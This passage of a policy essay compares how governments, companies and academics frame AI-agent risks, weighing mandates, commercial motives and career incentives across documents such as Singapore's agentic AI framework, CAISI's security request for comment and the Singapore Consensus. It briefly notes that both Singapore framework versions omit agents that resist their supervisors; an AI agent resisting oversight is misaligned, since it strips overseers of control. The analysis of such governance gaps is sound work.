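Schiff and colleagues found that older government documents put much more emphasis on unemployment and economic growth than those from companies or NGOs. They concluded that an "economic logic" drove many of the government documents, often more openly than it did the companies'. Government documents on agents also favour adoption, but they barely mention job loss. If a desire for growth made officials avoid the subject, the older documents should have avoided it too.

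An agency's mandate is a better explanation than a wish to promote adoption. The older documents included national AI strategies, in which employment was an obvious subject, whereas much of the guidance on agents comes from bodies responsible for digital industry or cyber security. The six cyber agencies told organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, which agencies mainly seeking adoption would be unlikely to do.

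CAISI's request for comment on agent security (Federal Register, 2026) shows both motives. It warns that security risks could affect public safety, undermine consumers' confidence and "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations". CAISI wanted the replies to help with its work on evaluating AI, measuring its security and writing technical guidelines, none of which concerns employment.

Governments aren't the only ones who want AI to be adopted. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues from all three sectors, says that uncertainty about safety is holding adoption back. If all the sectors share this motive, it can't explain the differences between them.

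The explanation from academic careers has the least evidence. Chan and colleagues' long list of possible harms fits it, as does Hammond and colleagues' focus on failures that require several agents. The Berkeley profile fits less well because it mostly assembles controls that others had already proposed. The first AI Agent Index shows a related difference, in openness. Casper and colleagues found that code was available for 16 of 18 academic agents, and their totals imply that it was available for only 17 of 49 company agents. Incentives probably explain much of that gap, because academics gain recognition when others use their code, while a company that releases its code may lose its advantage over competitors.

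Academics can also benefit from what they recommend. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to data on how people use AI, which would help researchers like themselves. They may still be right that outsiders can't check the companies' claims without that access.

### Three closer comparisons

Comparing whole sectors mixes many differences together. Some documents have more in common, and comparing those makes it easier to rule explanations out.

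Google DeepMind's ethics report and Google's security paper come from the same corporate group but list different harms, so a company's overall commercial interests don't dictate a single list. This contrast doesn't rule out an effect from those interests, because the documents also differ in date, authors and intended reader. Commercial pressure may also have grown, since Strauss and colleagues describe Google DeepMind as moving away from pure research as it took on the Gemini product. A second ethics report from the same laboratory, with the same brief, would be a much better test.

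Singapore revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and version 1.5 has stronger safeguards than version 1.0. This is good evidence that companies don't simply weaken whatever officials show them, because feedback meant mainly to protect the companies should have led to weaker safeguards.

But version 1.0 already had some company influence, because IMDA used private-sector feedback to write it, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners notes in *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The requests that IMDA refused are unknown, and the comparison cannot explain why both versions leave out agents that resist their supervisors.

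Companies don't always gain from weaker guidance. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) names PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google among the companies in the framework's case studies, which are good publicity for them. Longer guidance may also bring more work to a law firm such as Rajah & Tann, which contributed some of the additions. Extra safeguards therefore don't prove that commercial interests lost.

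The replies to CAISI are the best of the three tests, because everyone answered the same questions for the same reader within about two months. The date and the intended reader therefore can't explain why Okta emphasised digital identity while GoDaddy proposed a naming service. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint body, points out that agents can also help defenders by finding unknown flaws in software. This is true, and companies selling such agents would naturally want to say it.

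The replies don't show whether respondents were guided by their interests or their expertise. Okta sells identity management and also knows a lot about identity, so either could explain its answer. CAISI asked about security, so the omission of job loss is weak evidence of anyone's motives. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* sought the views of industry, academia and the security community, and did not single out consumers or workers.

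Academics were much less speculative here than in Chan and colleagues' paper. Two American computing research bodies sent a joint reply, summarised in daily.dev's *Assessing security considerations for artificial intelligence*, that raised practical problems such as how to give credentials to an agent and who is accountable for a security failure. They asked for more research, as the career explanation would predict, but did not try to list every possible harm. The breadth of some academic work may therefore come from the questions its authors chose.

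### People who cross sectors

Academics, developers and officials are often the same people, although explanations based on sectors assume they are different. Tegan Maharaj, who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, helped steer the Singapore Consensus alongside an IMDA official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. Alan Chan contributed to the Consensus and gave feedback on drafts of *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Stephen Casper led the first index, helped supervise the second and was one of three lead writers of the Consensus. Its contributors also included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

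This overlap makes it harder to attribute a document's choice of harms to its authors' sector. It also allows a rough comparison of documents the same person helped produce in different settings. Chan and colleagues emphasized systemic harm and concentrated power, while the Consensus's companion report on agents excludes harm that spreads through society to uninvolved people. If Maharaj's views had not changed, the narrower scope probably reflects the report's purpose and the need for agreement. The comparison is weak, however, because one committee member can't decide the scope of a document with more than 100 contributors and may have disagreed with the scope chosen.

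The need for agreement also gives groups an incentive to choose priorities that every member can accept. Bengio and colleagues argue that shared research priorities often benefit every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. Concentrated power is unlikely to become a shared priority, because some members could lose a great deal if it were reduced. Manipulation is easier to include, and Bengio and colleagues' main report calls for research on AI that reinforces users' harmful beliefs. A joint document can therefore omit a harm even if most of its contributors take it seriously.

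### Motive and merit

Even a complete set of drafts might not reveal why an organisation published a framework. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) lists six possible motives: to benefit society, to gain an advantage, to guide the organisation's own plans, to influence outsiders such as regulators, to look responsible, and to look like a leader. Several can operate at once, and different divisions of the same company may want different things, so sorting documents into sincere and cynical ones would miss these mixtures. Singapore's claim that its framework was the first of its kind could reflect a wish to look like a leader, but the country may also have wanted to help companies use agents safely.

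A self-interested recommendation can still be correct. If a company that sells sandboxes recommends running agents in them, readers can assess the advice by finding out whether sandboxes contain agents. Even a disinterested academic could recommend a control that doesn't work. Motive is more useful for deciding where to look for omissions. For example, a reader of a developer's framework might check whether it covers harms that the developer profits from.

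Motive also matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone can work out that a $500 spending limit would block a $1,200 plane ticket, whoever proposed the limit. OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent requires more trust, because the company ran the tests on its own product. That is a good reason to want an independent test, but not evidence that the estimate is wrong.
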